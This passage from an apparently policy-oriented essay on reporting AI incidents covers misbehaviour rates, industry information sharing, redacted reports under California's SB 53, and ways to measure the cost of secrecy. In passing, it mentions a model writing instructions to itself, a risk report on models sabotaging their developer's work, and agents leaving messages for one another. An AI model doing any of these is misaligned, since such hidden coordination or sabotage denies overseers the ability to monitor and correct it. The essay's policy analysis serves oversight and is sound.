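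No company could investigate every such episode in depth. In the case of the model that wrote instructions to itself, OpenAI counted 27 affected summaries and treated them as one incident. But a million training attempts would contain 20,000 cases of mild biased reasoning at the rate Anthropic found late in Mythos 5's training. Most of these cases don't need a causal report and will never get one. Developers could publish rates for each kind of misbehaviour in each model and save full investigations for severe cases, new kinds of behaviour, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would help reveal serious causes behind events that look minor.

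Anthropic plans regular reports on what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it will report and when. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Without set criteria, a company can publish the incidents it has already fixed and leave out the ones it can't explain.

Companies can also share information with one another without making it public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members can in principle exchange details that would be dangerous to publish. But the other members are a developer's main competitors, so it has the same commercial reasons to hide a training method from them as from anyone else. The retailer,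 which only uses a model built by another company, would not hear about the problem.

The Forum is most promising for causes outside training. For example, a warning to check Irregular's test environments for an open connection would have revealed nothing valuable about Claude, and Irregular could have sent it to every client the day it learned of the error.

### A full report and a redacted one

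A company could write two versions of its report, a full one for an authority and a redacted one for the public. It would mark each passage it wanted to remove and give a reason, and someone with access to both versions would decide whether the reason was good enough. The public version would show where passages had been removed and what kind of information they contained.

In 2025, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR a fuller version of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and METR (2025) compared it with the public version. METR found that the redactions were accurately marked and, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic had published. Readers of the public report could therefore be more confident that Anthropic hadn't hidden a serious problem. Unlike an authority, however, METR could only comment on the redactions, not overrule them.

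SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish. They must still describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. California could extend this rule to incident reports and also require developers to state the causes.

Companies should decide whether to redact a detail based on whether a reader needs it to make a repair. For example, OpenAI's full report could give the exact budget of each agent, while the public version says only that some budgets were far above those of its public products. Another developer would still know to check what its agents do with very large budgets. If the public version didn't mention budgets, the developer might check only its network connections.

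An authority with full reports from several companies could also find causes that no single company could see. Suppose three developers each report one case of agents leaving messages for one another, and each treats it as a rare accident. From the confidential reports, the authority learns that all three had rewarded agents for collaborating during training. It could publish a warning about this kind of training without naming the companies or describing their methods.

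This works only if the authority has staff who understand the reports well enough to judge whether a training detail is a trade secret or the main cause. The office that receives SB 53 reports deals mainly with emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, so it would need such staff. A store of full reports from every large developer would also be an attractive target for spies. A company worried about spying might write less in the full version, so legislators would have to let the authority inspect the records behind it.

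### How to measure what secrecy costs

Nobody has measured whether AI developers repeat failures because others kept the causes secret. The best reason to suspect that they do comes from aviation, where Haunschild and Sullivan found that accident rates at the major carriers fell as the whole industry gained experience. The message boards reported at other companies are weaker evidence, because they could have appeared before anyone had a lesson to share.

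An authority with full reports could check the dates. For each incident, it would ask whether another company already knew of the same cause, and whether that company had published it. Suppose that companies published 40 causes, of which 6 led to an incident at another company within a year. They withheld 30 others, of which 9 did. The rates are 15% and 30%. If publication explained the whole difference, publishing the 30 withheld causes would have prevented between four and five incidents:

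30 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 4.5.

If published causes recur less often than withheld ones, publication might not be the reason, because companies choose what to withhold. They are more likely to withhold faults from training, which may recur more often because they are harder to fix. To test the effect of publication, the authority could take minor causes that companies had agreed to release, publish a random half immediately and hold the rest for six months. If both groups of causes led to equally many incidents at other companies during those months, the delay did little harm. The authority would have to exclude any cause too dangerous to hold back.

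The effect of redactions would be easier to test. Researchers could randomly assign engineers to read either the full text of several finished reports, under a confidentiality agreement, or the public versions. Each engineer would propose repairs for their own company's systems, and judges would grade the proposals without knowing which version the engineer had read. If both groups did equally well, companies would have good evidence to offer critics of their redactions. If readers of the public versions did worse only when the cause lay in training, legislators would know to question redactions about training first.
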